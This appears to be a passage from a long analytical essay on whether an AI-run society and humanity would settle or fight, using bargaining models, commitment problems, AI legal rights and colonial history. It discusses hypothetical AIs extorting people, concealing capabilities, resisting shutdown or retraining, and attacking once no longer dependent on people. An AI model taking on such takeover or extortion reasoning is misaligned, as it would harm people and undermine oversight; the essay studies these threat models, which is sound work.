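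Wars waste resources too. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that rational states should therefore nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this reasoning to AI. He treats war as a costly lottery, in which side A wins everything with probability p, side B wins everything otherwise, and the fighting destroys a share d of what they are fighting over. On average A gets p(1 − d) from war and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer a settlement to war if A's share lies between

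p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

This is the bargaining range. If p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, A can get between 0.4 and 0.6, as each sister could. The width of the range always equals d, because settling saves what the war would have destroyed.

A much stronger opponent would leave people with far less. Suppose the AIs have a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of the world's resources. The AIs would refuse any share below 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and people would refuse any share below 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%, so a deal would leave people with about 1% to 2%.

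| AIs' chance of winning | Share the war would destroy | What people could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 99% | 20% | 1–21% |
| 99% | 1% | 1–2% |
| 100% | 1% | 0–1% |

If the AIs are certain to win a war, people can get no more from a settlement than the war would destroy. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that an AI that doesn't care about people is deterred only by the losses it would take in the process.

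The present division of property doesn't appear in the formulas. If people owned 60% of the world's resources and the AIs owned 40%, but the AIs expected to get 98% by fighting, they would rather fight than accept the existing division. To keep the peace, people would have to hand over nearly everything they owned.

Goldstein intends the model for AIs about as powerful as humanity. He thinks it does not apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the losses from a conflict shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger. An AI-run society might be close to overwhelmingly stronger than people, so the 1% to 2% is better read as a sign of how quickly the range narrows than as a forecast.

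### Why a settlement might still be ruinous

Matthew Barnett thinks AIs would probably compromise with people rather than fight them. In a discussion under a forum post by Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he argued that the losses war brings do more to keep the peace than shared values do. Economists often model people, companies and countries as if they didn't care about one another, and in these models they rarely fight. Barnett sees no reason why AIs with strange goals would be different. He also objects to calling people "disempowered" without saying how they would live. People might receive less than 1% of the world's income and still have a high standard of living, which he considers acceptable and roughly the most likely outcome.

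The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes challenged this in the comments on Barnett (2024), *Consider granting AIs freedom*. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth. Paying would be better for both sides than a pandemic, so it counts as a settlement, but most people would call it extortion. The AI could repeat the threat five minutes later and ask for more. As people became weaker, Byrnes argued, the terms could worsen until the AIs offered them only a painless death for not resisting, which would still be better for both sides than a war that people were sure to lose.

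Barnett replied that AIs might sometimes extort people, but that he didn't expect them to leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed. He thought the economy would produce more in total, and people could have something like a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this view.

The costly lottery can't settle this disagreement, because it gives people's share of the world's resources but not how much that share would buy. If people had everything before AI and kept 1%, total output would have to grow a hundredfold to leave them as well off. An economy that doubled every two years would take about thirteen years to get there, and people would be poorer in the meantime. The AIs might also be least willing to share during those years, since a power station they kept early on could help them build many more.

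### When the two sides disagree about the odds

The two sides may not settle if both expect to do well in a war. In the discussion that Leong started, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined AIs that put their chance of winning at 99% and people who put their own at 50%. If war would destroy 1% of the world's resources, the AIs would insist on about 98% of the total and the people on 49.5%, which adds up to well over 100%. With those beliefs, a settlement would be possible only if war would destroy at least about a third of the resources.

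Goldstein thinks AIs and people are unusually likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war against each other. AI abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and people may assume that AIs could never be more than obedient servants. Each side might also bluff. Barnett pointed out that people misjudge one another too, yet most of the world is at peace at any given time. Dai replied that people can judge their chances in human wars from a long record of past ones, which they lack for wars with AIs.

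An AI-run society could correct people's mistake by showing them what it could do. But a convincing demonstration of a weapon might do a lot of damage or reveal how to defend against it. Even if both sides agreed on the odds, people might refuse a deal that the AIs could break once they were stronger.

### The parts of Mohseni's model

The costly lottery also leaves out anything people could supply. Mohseni's model includes people's work and threats, and compares the resulting terms with life before AI. The model divides one unit of resources, which stands for all the world's land, energy and materials.

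| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Share of resources that people get | Depends on the bargain |
| κ | AI output from one unit of resources | 100 |
| θ | Independence | Varies |
| x̄ | Share that keeps people productive | 0.1 |
| s | Productivity of resources in human hands, compared with before AI | 5 |
| x_h | Needed share | 0.2 |
| δ | Exposure | 0.5 |
| γ | Retaliation cost | 0 at first |

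People get a share x, and the AIs turn the remaining 1 − x into whatever they want. As long as people get at least x̄, which pays for the food, housing and institutions that keep them working, the AIs produce κ(1 − x). If people get less, their cooperation breaks down and the AIs produce only θκ(1 − x).

Human well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people have, s is how productive those resources are in human hands, and e is about 2.718. Well-being rises steeply at first and then levels off, because the first meal matters more than the fifth meal. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach that level again when sx = 1, so the share they need, x_h, is 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only one-fifth of them to live as well as before.

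If bargaining fails, people are left with (1 − δ) × 0.63, and the AIs are left with θκ minus γκ for any damage people do. Care, α, is 0 from here on, so the AIs give people nothing out of kindness.

### What AIs would pay for cooperation

If θ = 0.7, the AIs can produce 70 by themselves. With people's cooperation, they produce 80 after giving people 20% of the resources and 70 after giving them 30%, so they would give at most 30%. People need 20% to get back to the pre-AI baseline, so any share between 20% and 30% would leave both sides better off than they would be without each other.

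If θ = 0.85, the AIs would give at most 15%, and no trade could bring people back to the baseline. In general, trade can keep people above it only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

The formula uses the larger of the two shares because a deal must give people enough both to keep working and to restore their old standard of living. In the example, the limit is 0.8. If people needed 30% of the resources to stay productive, the limit would be 0.7.

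The AIs' capability, κ, has dropped out. AIs that were ten times as productive could make 700 alone, or keep 800 after giving people 20%, so they would still gain by cooperating. Greater capability weakens people's position in this part of the model only if it also helps the AIs manage without them.

### What a threat adds

Now suppose θ = 0.9, so that people's cooperation is worth at most 10% of the resources. If people could also destroy 15% of the AIs' output, a breakdown would leave the AIs with 75 instead of 90, and they would give up to 25% to avoid it. With threats included, people can stay above the baseline only if

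x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Here x_h is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.25, so suitable terms exist. Neither the work nor the threat would have been enough alone.

Once θ reaches 1, people's only leverage is the threat to destroy AI output, and they must be able to destroy more than 20% of it. Being able to destroy 30% would be enough. But if AI output grows tenfold and people can still destroy only the same amount, that amount is just 3% of output, far below the 20% threshold.

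Growth could also help people. If AI had made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands instead of five times, x_h would be 0.01 and a threat worth 3% would be enough. People might get 1% to 2% from the costly lottery, and they could live as well as before on 2% if their resources were fifty times as productive, or on 1% if a hundred times. Barnett's comfortable retirement is possible under these conditions.

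A hundredfold improvement is easier to imagine for medicine or entertainment than for food. At today's yields, people need about 8% of the world's land to live on and grow crops, so they would need a far more compact way of producing food to manage on 1%. Mohseni notes that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, whereas an AI with an open-ended goal could use any amount.

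Another disadvantage of threats is that AIs paying people only to prevent damage would be better off if people disappeared, whereas AIs that need people's work would lose it.

### Why AIs might pay much less than they could afford

A mining company that owns the only houses and shop in a remote valley may pay its miners just enough to keep them fit for work, however valuable the ore is. The miners accept because they would be worse off without the job.

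In Mohseni's model, bargaining power decides where the terms fall between the least people would accept and the most the AIs would give. If two sides could gain $100 by agreeing and one had 90% of the bargaining power, that side would get $90. Bargaining power comes from advantages such as being able to wait longer, decide faster or commit to a position. As the AIs' share approaches 100%, people get either what they would have without an agreement or just enough to keep them working, whichever is higher.

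With δ = 0.5, people's disagreement point is half of 0.63, or 0.32. The 10% of resources that keeps them working gives them 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.39, which is 62% of the 0.63 they had before AI. This is true even if θ = 0 and the AIs could produce nothing without them. In that case the AIs would be better off giving people nearly everything than losing their work, but 10% is enough to keep people working.

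The next table applies Mohseni's formulas to the same example, with people's well-being before AI set at 100.

| Independence (θ) | Equal bargaining power | AIs have 90% of the power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 111 | 69 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 62 |
| 0.85 | 68 | 62 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 |

In the last row, the AIs would give at most 5% of the resources, which is too little to keep people working, so there is no deal and people fall to their disagreement point. In the third row, some terms would restore the baseline, but people don't get them even with equal bargaining power.

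People could therefore fall below the baseline while the AIs still needed them badly. Mohseni follows a hypothetical path on which the AIs gain independence and bargaining power together while people's exposure rises. Trade could keep people above the baseline until θ reached 0.67, but on this path it stops doing so at about 0.34. The AIs then have roughly 60% of the bargaining power, but would still lose about two-thirds of their output if people stopped cooperating.

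### When AIs compete for people

If several AIs wanted people's help, people might be able to get better terms by making them compete. Mohseni considers a case in which AIs bid for the cooperation of the human population, which can work with only one of them. Each AI will raise its offer until winning is no better than losing, which happens when people get a share of 1 − θ. This competition gives people the full value of their cooperation, even if each AI would have been a very tough negotiator on its own.

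If θ = 0.5, people in the example get half of the resources and their well-being rises to 145. If θ = 0.9, they get 10% and their well-being falls to 62. If θ = 1, nobody bids. AIs that are copies of one model, or that belong to one developer, might also agree not to bid against each other. People could undercut each other too, unless they controlled a chokepoint together.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that competition could protect people even from AIs that simply take what they want. Suppose people in one region mine zinc. An AI could take everything they have and get 100 tonnes this year, but some would then flee to a rival AI that took less, leaving the first AI with only 10 tonnes in each later year. If it took 40 tonnes a year, they would stay. Taking everything gets the AI 60 tonnes more this year but 30 tonnes less in each later year.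 It does better to take 40 if it values a tonne next year at more than two-thirds of a tonne now.

The same calculation applies if people have nowhere to flee but stop working hard once they have lost everything. A single dominant AI would then tax people instead of taking everything they own, much as a king who expects to rule for decades might leave his peasants enough seed to plant. Thompson notes that even an AI that enslaved people would have reason to feed, treat and educate them if this raised their output.

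He expects AIs to be patient because they don't age, but fast growth could still make them impatient. If an AI could double its resources every year, a tonne now would become two tonnes by next year, so it would value next year's tonne at half of today's and would strip the miners. If doubling took two years, it would value next year's tonne at about 0.71 of today's and would narrowly prefer to tax them.

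Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could produce only what they needed to live on, leaving little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI paid in advance. He cites the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa, where traders used credit in a similar way.

He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an AI that cares little about the future. But his argument requires people's work to be worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive. Otherwise the AI would have no reason to compete for them, tax them fairly or pay them in advance.

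### An AI that wants nothing people have

Barnett expects AIs to have as little reason to harm people who have lost their influence as most readers have to harm hunter-gatherers. Hunter-gatherers are few and control very little, so they never get in the way of most readers' plans.

In Mohseni's model, people's exposure, δ, is 0 if an AI can get everything it wants without touching anything they have. Their disagreement point is then 100, and no bargainer can leave them with less. They would be as well off as before AI, despite having no leverage. Mohseni predicts worse terms only when δ is above 0.

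The history of hunter-gatherers suggests that δ might not stay at 0. Farmers took over most of the land hunter-gatherers once used, usually for fields and pasture, and many of the groups that remain live in deserts, Arctic regions or dense forests that farmers had little use for. People occupy much of the world's best land, and their power stations and mines would be useful to almost any AI that wanted to expand. An AI with a modest goal might never need these resources, but one that always had a use for more energy would eventually want them.

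An AI might also do harm as a side effect. Thompson treats pollution as a kind of theft, because the polluter lowers the value of what other people own without paying them. A patient AI that lived off people's output would limit its pollution to protect that output, but an AI that got nothing from people would not have this reason to limit it.

Reducing people's exposure can help them even if it doesn't fall to 0. Against a very strong bargainer, people in the example get 62 whether θ is 0 or 0.8, so making the AIs more dependent wouldn't improve people's terms. Cutting exposure (δ) from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise people's disagreement point to 90, and they would get at least that. Stored food and locally run power stations could therefore do more for people than a vital job, provided the AIs couldn't take the stores and power stations too.

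### How far to trust the numbers

Mohseni assumes that as AIs become more capable, they will need people less, have less to fear from them and bargain better, while people become more exposed. But new kinds of human work could keep the AIs dependent on people.

The model also makes human cooperation all or nothing, so that it fails completely if people get 9% of the resources and works perfectly if they get 10%. Real workers who are tired, ill or badly trained usually produce less without stopping. AIs would therefore give them more resources as long as each extra unit produced more than one unit of output, and people's share could end up above or below 10%.

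The well-being formula can't go above 1, or 158 on the scale where the pre-AI baseline is 100, so it may understate how well people could live in a very rich world. This cap affects how the two sides divide the gains, but not the share people need to reach 100.

Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values to see how much the results depended on them. In 62% of the combinations, terms existed that would leave both people and AIs that don't care about people better off than they would be without each other. The two sides reached such terms in only 37%. They did so in 99.6% of the combinations where independence, exposure and the AIs' bargaining power were all low, and in 4.1% of those where all three were high. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not the chances of each outcome.

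He also tried other rules for dividing the gains on a smaller set of 512 combinations. People stayed above the baseline without care in 36% of cases under the usual rule, and in 59% under a rule that gave both sides equal gains. The 59% figure depends partly on the units used to measure each side's gain. The limits on θ and γ are more reliable because they hold under any of these rules, since they depend only on what each side would refuse.

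## Whether an agreement would last

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and could have promised never to make any, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had them, so Israel attacked while Iraq was still weak. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, because it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

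An agreement between people and an AI-run society could fail because of the commitment problem. Even if both sides preferred the agreement to a fight, it might collapse because one side didn't trust the other to keep it later.

### A fair split that doesn't last

Suppose people and AIs have 100 units of resources to divide now and will have another 900 to divide later, when the economy is larger. Today each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of everything, now and later. Each side can therefore expect 400 of the 1,000 units from fighting now. An equal split would give each side 500.

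But if the AIs' chance of winning later rises to 95%, by the costly-lottery formula they will give people at most 24% of the 900 units, and people will have to accept anything above 4%. If the two sides settle halfway, at 14%, people get 126 units.

| | People get | AIs get |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split, now and later | 500 | 500 |
| War now | 400 | 400 |
| Equal split now, new terms later | 176 | 824 |

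People do better by fighting now, which gives them an expected 400 units even though war wastes 200. The AIs could try to prevent this by giving people resources in advance, but they have only 100 units to offer. If they gave up all of those and later conceded the full 24% of later resources, people would get only 316. A promise of half the later resources would be enough if people could rely on it, but the AIs could later expect 684 units from a war and only 450 from keeping their word.

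Fearon's 1995 article on war identified this as one of the main reasons rational states might fight. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several seemingly different causes of war share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The size of the shift matters a great deal. If the AIs' chance of winning rose only to 60%, a halfway settlement would give people 378 units later, for a total of 428 with their 50 units now, so they would keep the peace.

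People would be tempted to attack preventively mainly in the years before AIs run the economy, while people still have a fair chance of winning. AIs that expected such an attack might strike first. Once the AIs were overwhelmingly stronger, people would have little to gain from war, and the danger would be that each renegotiation left them with worse terms.

### Why peace could be harder to keep with AIs

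Goldstein argues that wars between AIs and people are unusually likely because of poor information, fast shifts in power and a lack of shared conventions for limiting a war.

Poor information can prevent a settlement by leaving the two sides with different estimates of who would win, as in Wei Dai's example. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war. AIs sometimes behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Their strengths in a fight would also differ from people's. For example, a biological weapon that could kill millions of people would not harm software. AIs might also conceal what they can do.

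As for shifts in power, Goldstein expects AIs to keep improving as companies give them more computing and data. Some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up the research that improves them, as Claude already seems to be doing at Anthropic. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave less room for bargaining. In later work, Fearon argued that rational rivals can often keep bargaining through a gradual shift, and the political scientist Jack Levy notes that a fast shift gives the declining side less time to find allies or come to terms.

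Some bargains would shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground on Israel's border from which either side could threaten the other. Whoever got the heights would be stronger in every later dispute, so a compromise was hard to find. An off switch for AIs would pose the same problem. If the AIs accepted one, people could use it to demand more in the next negotiation. A switch that worked on only half of the data centres would still shift power, but by less.

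Wars can also escalate because the two sides have no obvious place to stop. If several people must all name the same number without talking, most choose 1. Schelling called such obvious choices focal points, and he thought they helped keep wars limited. An army can stop at a coastline or refrain from using poison gas, and its enemy will understand what it is doing. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Each side therefore wants to hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

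Many conventions of war work because each side has something similar to lose. Armies may spare enemy civilians in the hope that the enemy will spare theirs. But AIs might have no civilians, and their data centres might stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if AIs attacked that city.

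The AIs he has in mind might exist mostly as software, but an AI-run society would have power stations and factories to protect. So the two sides could at least agree to leave each other's power and water supplies alone. That would be difficult if they shared a grid, and AIs that could easily repair their own supplies would have little reason to agree.

### Halting AI progress

People could also respond to a coming shift in power by trying to stop it. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. In the first, people and AIs reach an agreement. People can then halt the development of more capable and independent AI, which keeps the agreement in force, or allow that development and negotiate again with stronger AIs.

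Suppose the first agreement gives people a well-being of 110, where 100 is the pre-AI baseline, and lets the AIs produce 50 units of whatever they want. If development continues, the AIs will be able to produce 1,000 units, but they will also be strong enough to hold people's well-being down to 70. People therefore do better by halting development, which leaves the AIs at 50 units and means everyone misses out on the growth.

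If the AIs could guarantee people a well-being of 120, which would take 200 units, people would be 10 points better off than if they had halted development, and the AIs would have 800 units instead of 50. Mohseni proves that if AIs can bind themselves in advance to a later division, people will halt development only when no later division would be better for both sides than halting. Without such a promise, people have the most reason to halt when they expect the AIs to become very independent and good at bargaining, and expect to become very exposed themselves.

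If the AIs cared enough about people, that could also solve the problem, because people would expect good terms later. Otherwise, the AIs' promise needs enforcement that they may one day be clever enough to get around. Mohseni recommends building the means of enforcement while people can still halt development, because the terms of any later promise would reflect the AIs' greater power.

The model makes halting look easier than it would be. In the model, humanity is a single decision-maker, and halting preserves the existing terms exactly. In practice, every country and company able to build stronger AI would have to stop and stay stopped, though each could gain by secretly continuing. People might also have to halt development before they were sure the AIs would treat them badly.

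### Replacing one big promise with many small ones

A homeowner can sue a builder who takes payment in advance and disappears, so the builder has a reason to finish the job. Salib and Goldstein hope that contracts could make promises to cooperate between people and AIs believable in the same way.

Their starting point is the attack-or-ignore game described earlier.

| | People attack | People ignore the AIs |
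|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs ignore people | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. "Attacking" here includes a company switching an AI off or retraining it to have different goals.

Promising not to switch AIs off probably wouldn't solve the problem. Every protection of this kind requires people to give something up, so AIs could expect people to withdraw it when the sacrifice became large. It may also be impossible to make the protection generous enough. The AIs would need a payoff of more than 1,000 to remain peaceful while people exploited their work, and people would need to keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave the AIs alone. Together these come to more than 4,000, so there is enough to satisfy both if a lone attacker gets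 5,000, but not if it gets 3,999.

A contract not to attack would be no better, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to sue. But courts can enforce ordinary sales. Suppose an AI agrees to supply a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a contract, the buyer would be tempted to take the vaccine and withhold the computing time. If each side can sue the other for cheating, both do better by keeping the bargain. The AI would also need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who harmed it.

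In the model, each side earns 3 from every completed trade. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking at the start. Salib and Goldstein think the prospect of so much trade would keep both sides peaceful.

Some evidence suggests that economic ties make peace more likely between groups of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But in neither study could one group do nearly everything better than the other.

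The numbers also depend on the AIs being patient. At one trade a day, 1,667 trades take about four and a half years, while an AI that attacked could invest its 5,000 at once. If it could increase its resources by more than about 25% a year, even an endless series of daily trades worth 3 each would be worth less than 5,000 now. An economy that doubled every two years would grow by about 41% a year. Trade could still prevent an attack if the gains from each trade grew too, but people's contribution would then have to become more valuable as the AIs improve.

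The trade must also have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, neither would then have future trade to protect, and each would be tempted to attack just before the other did. AIs that could predict when they would stop needing people might therefore turn on them before that date. Uncertainty about the date would make such an attack less likely.

Even if trade would be worth more than war, each side might attack because it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AIs these rights before AIs are dangerous. This would be more convincing than a statement of good intentions, because people would be giving up some of what the AIs produced when they could have kept it all. In Barnett's similar proposal, AIs with legal freedom would have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly.

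### When the trade is no longer worth having

Foreign companies can't vote in American elections, yet American courts enforce their contracts, and the government doesn't tax away everything they earn. Salib and Goldstein suggest this is because Americans benefit from doing business with them. By the same reasoning, AIs might respect the rights of people who had no vote, but only while the AIs benefited from trading with them.

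Salib and Goldstein accept that private law rights will do nothing for human safety if human work loses all its value. If the first AIs for which people consider legal rights are already high-power systems, with nothing to gain or fear from people, they write that people will die whether or not they grant those rights.

Rights could also leave people worse off. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on becoming stronger, and attack once it no longer needed people. Without rights, it would have attacked sooner, when people had a better chance of winning. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would bar AIs from improving their own abilities without human supervision, and from buying weapons or political influence. The law could even bar them from getting better at some jobs that people still did best.

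An agreement would last only if AIs had more to lose than to gain by breaking its rules. A fine could deter an AI that wanted to keep doing business with people, but not one that was about to take control of the courts. Governments would also have to detect an AI's improvements before it became too strong to punish.

An agreement might last longer if people became more useful or more dangerous to AIs. For example, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. AIs would lose much more from this than people would, so they might believe that people would use the system.

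### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether AIs share their values. His *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees no longer need an employer to value their skills. They want cheap goods and protection from theft, and can live comfortably among people who disagree with them about almost everything.

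Hanson adds an important condition, that the robots should keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. A robot that weakened people's rights would then also weaken its own. He argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live peacefully with strangers, and that the strangers need only be similar enough to use these methods too.

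Barnett makes a related argument about self-interest. If a government took the savings of everyone over 80, who mostly no longer work and could hardly fight back, younger people would wonder whether they would be next. AIs also become obsolete when better ones replace them, so they might want a society that lets its older members keep what they own. Guive Assadi makes the same point in *The case for AI property rights*, using Martin Niemöller's lines about people who said nothing when the Nazis came for others. He thinks property rights come more from the need to coordinate than from human nature, so AIs would have the same reason to respect them.

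*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with a reason for doubt, which is that powerful AIs would, it seems, take a person's property whenever it was worth more than the cost of taking it plus anything the person might produce with it. Barnett and Assadi would also count the danger to the AIs' own property as a cost.

Suppose AIs own 98 units and people own 2. If taking people's 2 units raised the chance that the AIs would later lose their own 98 by three percentage points, they would lose about 3 units on average, so they would do better to leave people alone. If the chance rose by only one point, they would gain by taking the property. As AIs became richer, people's 2 units would matter less to them and a much smaller risk would deter them. So, if Barnett is right about the risk, people's property might become safer as their share of the world's wealth fell.

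Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think that AIs might be able to take people's property without losing one another's trust. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book on the subject, they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's. They might even be able to check a partner's honesty by inspecting its mind, or jointly build a new AI that they both trusted. People couldn't join them in building such an AI, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

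Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. The mice choose by running across a board with the options written on it, and the humans are supposed to carry out the one they pick. Nobody can say exactly how this arrangement would end, but it is hard to believe that the mice would still be in charge many years later.

People have a better claim to be part of a legal system than hens or mice, because they can make contracts and explain when someone has broken one. Hanson's condition might hold if AIs and people had long used the same courts and owned shares in the same companies. It would then be hard to take people's property without disrupting AI businesses too. But the line between people and AIs is obvious, which makes it a natural place for AIs to agree that property rights end. Older AIs might still defend people if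 they feared that they would be excluded next.

Human history gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses the British settlers in Tasmania, who began taking over the island in 1803 without a treaty. Within about thirty years, killing and disease reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to about 200, while the settlers kept their own property rights.

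### Native nations between rival empires

The peoples around the Great Lakes of North America did much better for over a century. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how they and the French worked out a shared way of living between 1650 and the 1760s, when neither side could force the other to obey.

The French wanted furs and, above all, allies against Britain. By the 1750s France had only about 70,000 colonists in North America, while Britain had well over a million. The Native peoples wanted guns, cloth and metal goods, as well as help against their own enemies. They called the French governor their father. In their societies a father gave presents and settled quarrels but didn't give orders, and they expected the same of the governor.

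The two sides also had to agree on what to do about murder. French law required the killer's execution, while Native custom usually allowed the killer's relatives to compensate the victim's family. They developed a compromise in which Native leaders handed over the killer and the French often pardoned him. A Native nation that disliked its treatment could threaten to trade with the British, whose goods were often cheaper, but this could be dangerous. In 1752 a force allied with the French destroyed Pickawillany, a Miami town in present-day Ohio that had welcomed British traders, and killed its leader.

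After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, Native nations no longer had another empire to turn to. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, therefore saw no need to keep securing their friendship. He cut back the customary presents and restricted sales of gunpowder, which they needed for hunting.

In 1763 an alliance of Native peoples captured eight British forts and besieged two more. Britain recalled Amherst, brought back much of the gift-giving and forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. The Native nations regained some of what they had lost when France withdrew, because Britain wanted to avoid another expensive war.

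Rivalry returned after the American Revolution, this time between Britain and the United States. In 1783 Britain gave the United States the land south of the Great Lakes without consulting the Native nations who lived there, but it kept several forts and continued to supply those nations. In 1791 a Native confederacy killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle. Three years later a larger American army defeated the confederacy near a British fort, whose garrison refused to let the retreating warriors in. In a 1795 treaty the Native nations gave up most of present-day Ohio.

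Native nations in the Ohio region fought beside Britain again in the War of 1812. British negotiators at first demanded a separate Native territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the demand to get peace. After 1815 no rival empire was willing to fight for these nations. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, and by 1843 the last Native nation had left Ohio.

The end of imperial rivalry was probably not the only cause. The population of the United States grew from 3.9 million in 1790 to 12.9 million in 1830, so the settlers would have become much stronger anyway. But Amherst changed British policy within about a year of the French defeat, before the settler population could grow much. This is fairly good evidence that the rivalry had been helping Native nations.

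Treaties and courts did little to stop the decline. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native nations and broke many of them. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1838 the army began driving out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps 4,000 died.

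Later governments took land by changing the law. From 1887 the United States divided many reservations into private plots and sold much of the remaining land to settlers. Many Native owners then sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934. If the AIs could change the laws, Hanson's retired people could likewise lose their property without the AIs breaking any law.

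### Colonisers who wanted labour and colonisers who wanted land

The historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonisers who depended on local people's work from those who mainly wanted to live on their land. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), he argued that settlers who wanted land had a lasting reason to remove the people already on it, whether by killing them, driving them out or absorbing them into settler society.

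Britain couldn't have profited from India without Indian farmers, soldiers and clerks, so it had no reason to replace the population. In North America, settlers could farm without Native labor, either by themselves or with enslaved workers from Africa. Wolfe pointed out that American slave owners became richer when enslaved people had children, whereas more Native children meant more people with a claim to land. American officials often counted people of mixed African descent as black and people of mixed Native descent as no longer fully Native, which served the interests of slave owners and settlers.

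Being needed can give people little protection, as slavery and colonial India also show. Slave owners valued enslaved people's labour but treated them brutally, and famines killed millions of Indians under British rule.

An AI-run society might resemble British India at first, while it still needed people to build its chips and repair its power lines. As θ approached 1, it would become more like a settler society, with little need for people's work and more uses for their land. This could happen even if the AIs' feelings about people didn't change.

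### Where the comparison breaks down

Native nations had some advantages that people dealing with an AI-run society might lack. Most could feed themselves, though they came to depend on imported guns and powder. They were also fighting other human beings, and sometimes won. People who relied on AIs for food and electricity would have more to lose, and the difference in ability between them and the AIs could be much greater.

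Competition between AIs might also give people less leverage than competition between France and Britain gave Native nations. The two empires fought each other repeatedly, so each wanted Native allies. AIs that were copies of one model might not fight each other, and even rival AIs would stop competing for people's help once they no longer needed it.

In other ways people would be better off than Native nations were. European diseases killed a large part of the Native population, and people would have no reason to expect anything similar just from contact with AIs. Settlers wanted the fertile land that Native people used for farming and hunting, while AIs could build in deserts or perhaps in space. People also have a chance to shape the goals of AIs and write the laws they start with, which is influence no Native nation had over the settlers.

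A promise can regain its force long after the weaker side has lost its power. In the 1850s, Native nations in what is now Washington State signed treaties that gave up most of their land but kept their right to fish in their usual places. State officials restricted their fishing for decades. In 1974 a federal judge, George Boldt, ruled that the treaties entitled them to up to half of the salmon catch, and in 1979 the Supreme Court largely agreed. The Native nations couldn't have forced the state to give up the fish, but they had a written promise, lawyers to argue for it, and a federal government that was by then willing to enforce it.

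## Whether people would be spared without leverage

Half of Washington State's salmon was worth a lot to the people who fished for it but very little to the American economy as a whole. Enforcing the treaties would therefore cost the country almost nothing, but it still depended on the federal government being willing to do it.

Suppose an AI-run society needs nothing from people (θ = 1) and they can't damage it (γ = 0). People then have no leverage, and the society will spare them only if it cares more about them than about whatever else it could do with the resources they use. Several writers have tried to estimate how much the society would give up by sparing people, and most think the amount would be tiny in the long run. They disagree much more about whether AIs would care about people at all.

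### What it would cost to let the Sun shine

Some people expect superintelligent AIs to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), considers an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for Earth. The Earth's radius, r, is about 6,400 kilometres and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 million kilometres. The share of the Sun's light that reaches it is

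πr² ÷ 4πd² = r² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than half a billionth.

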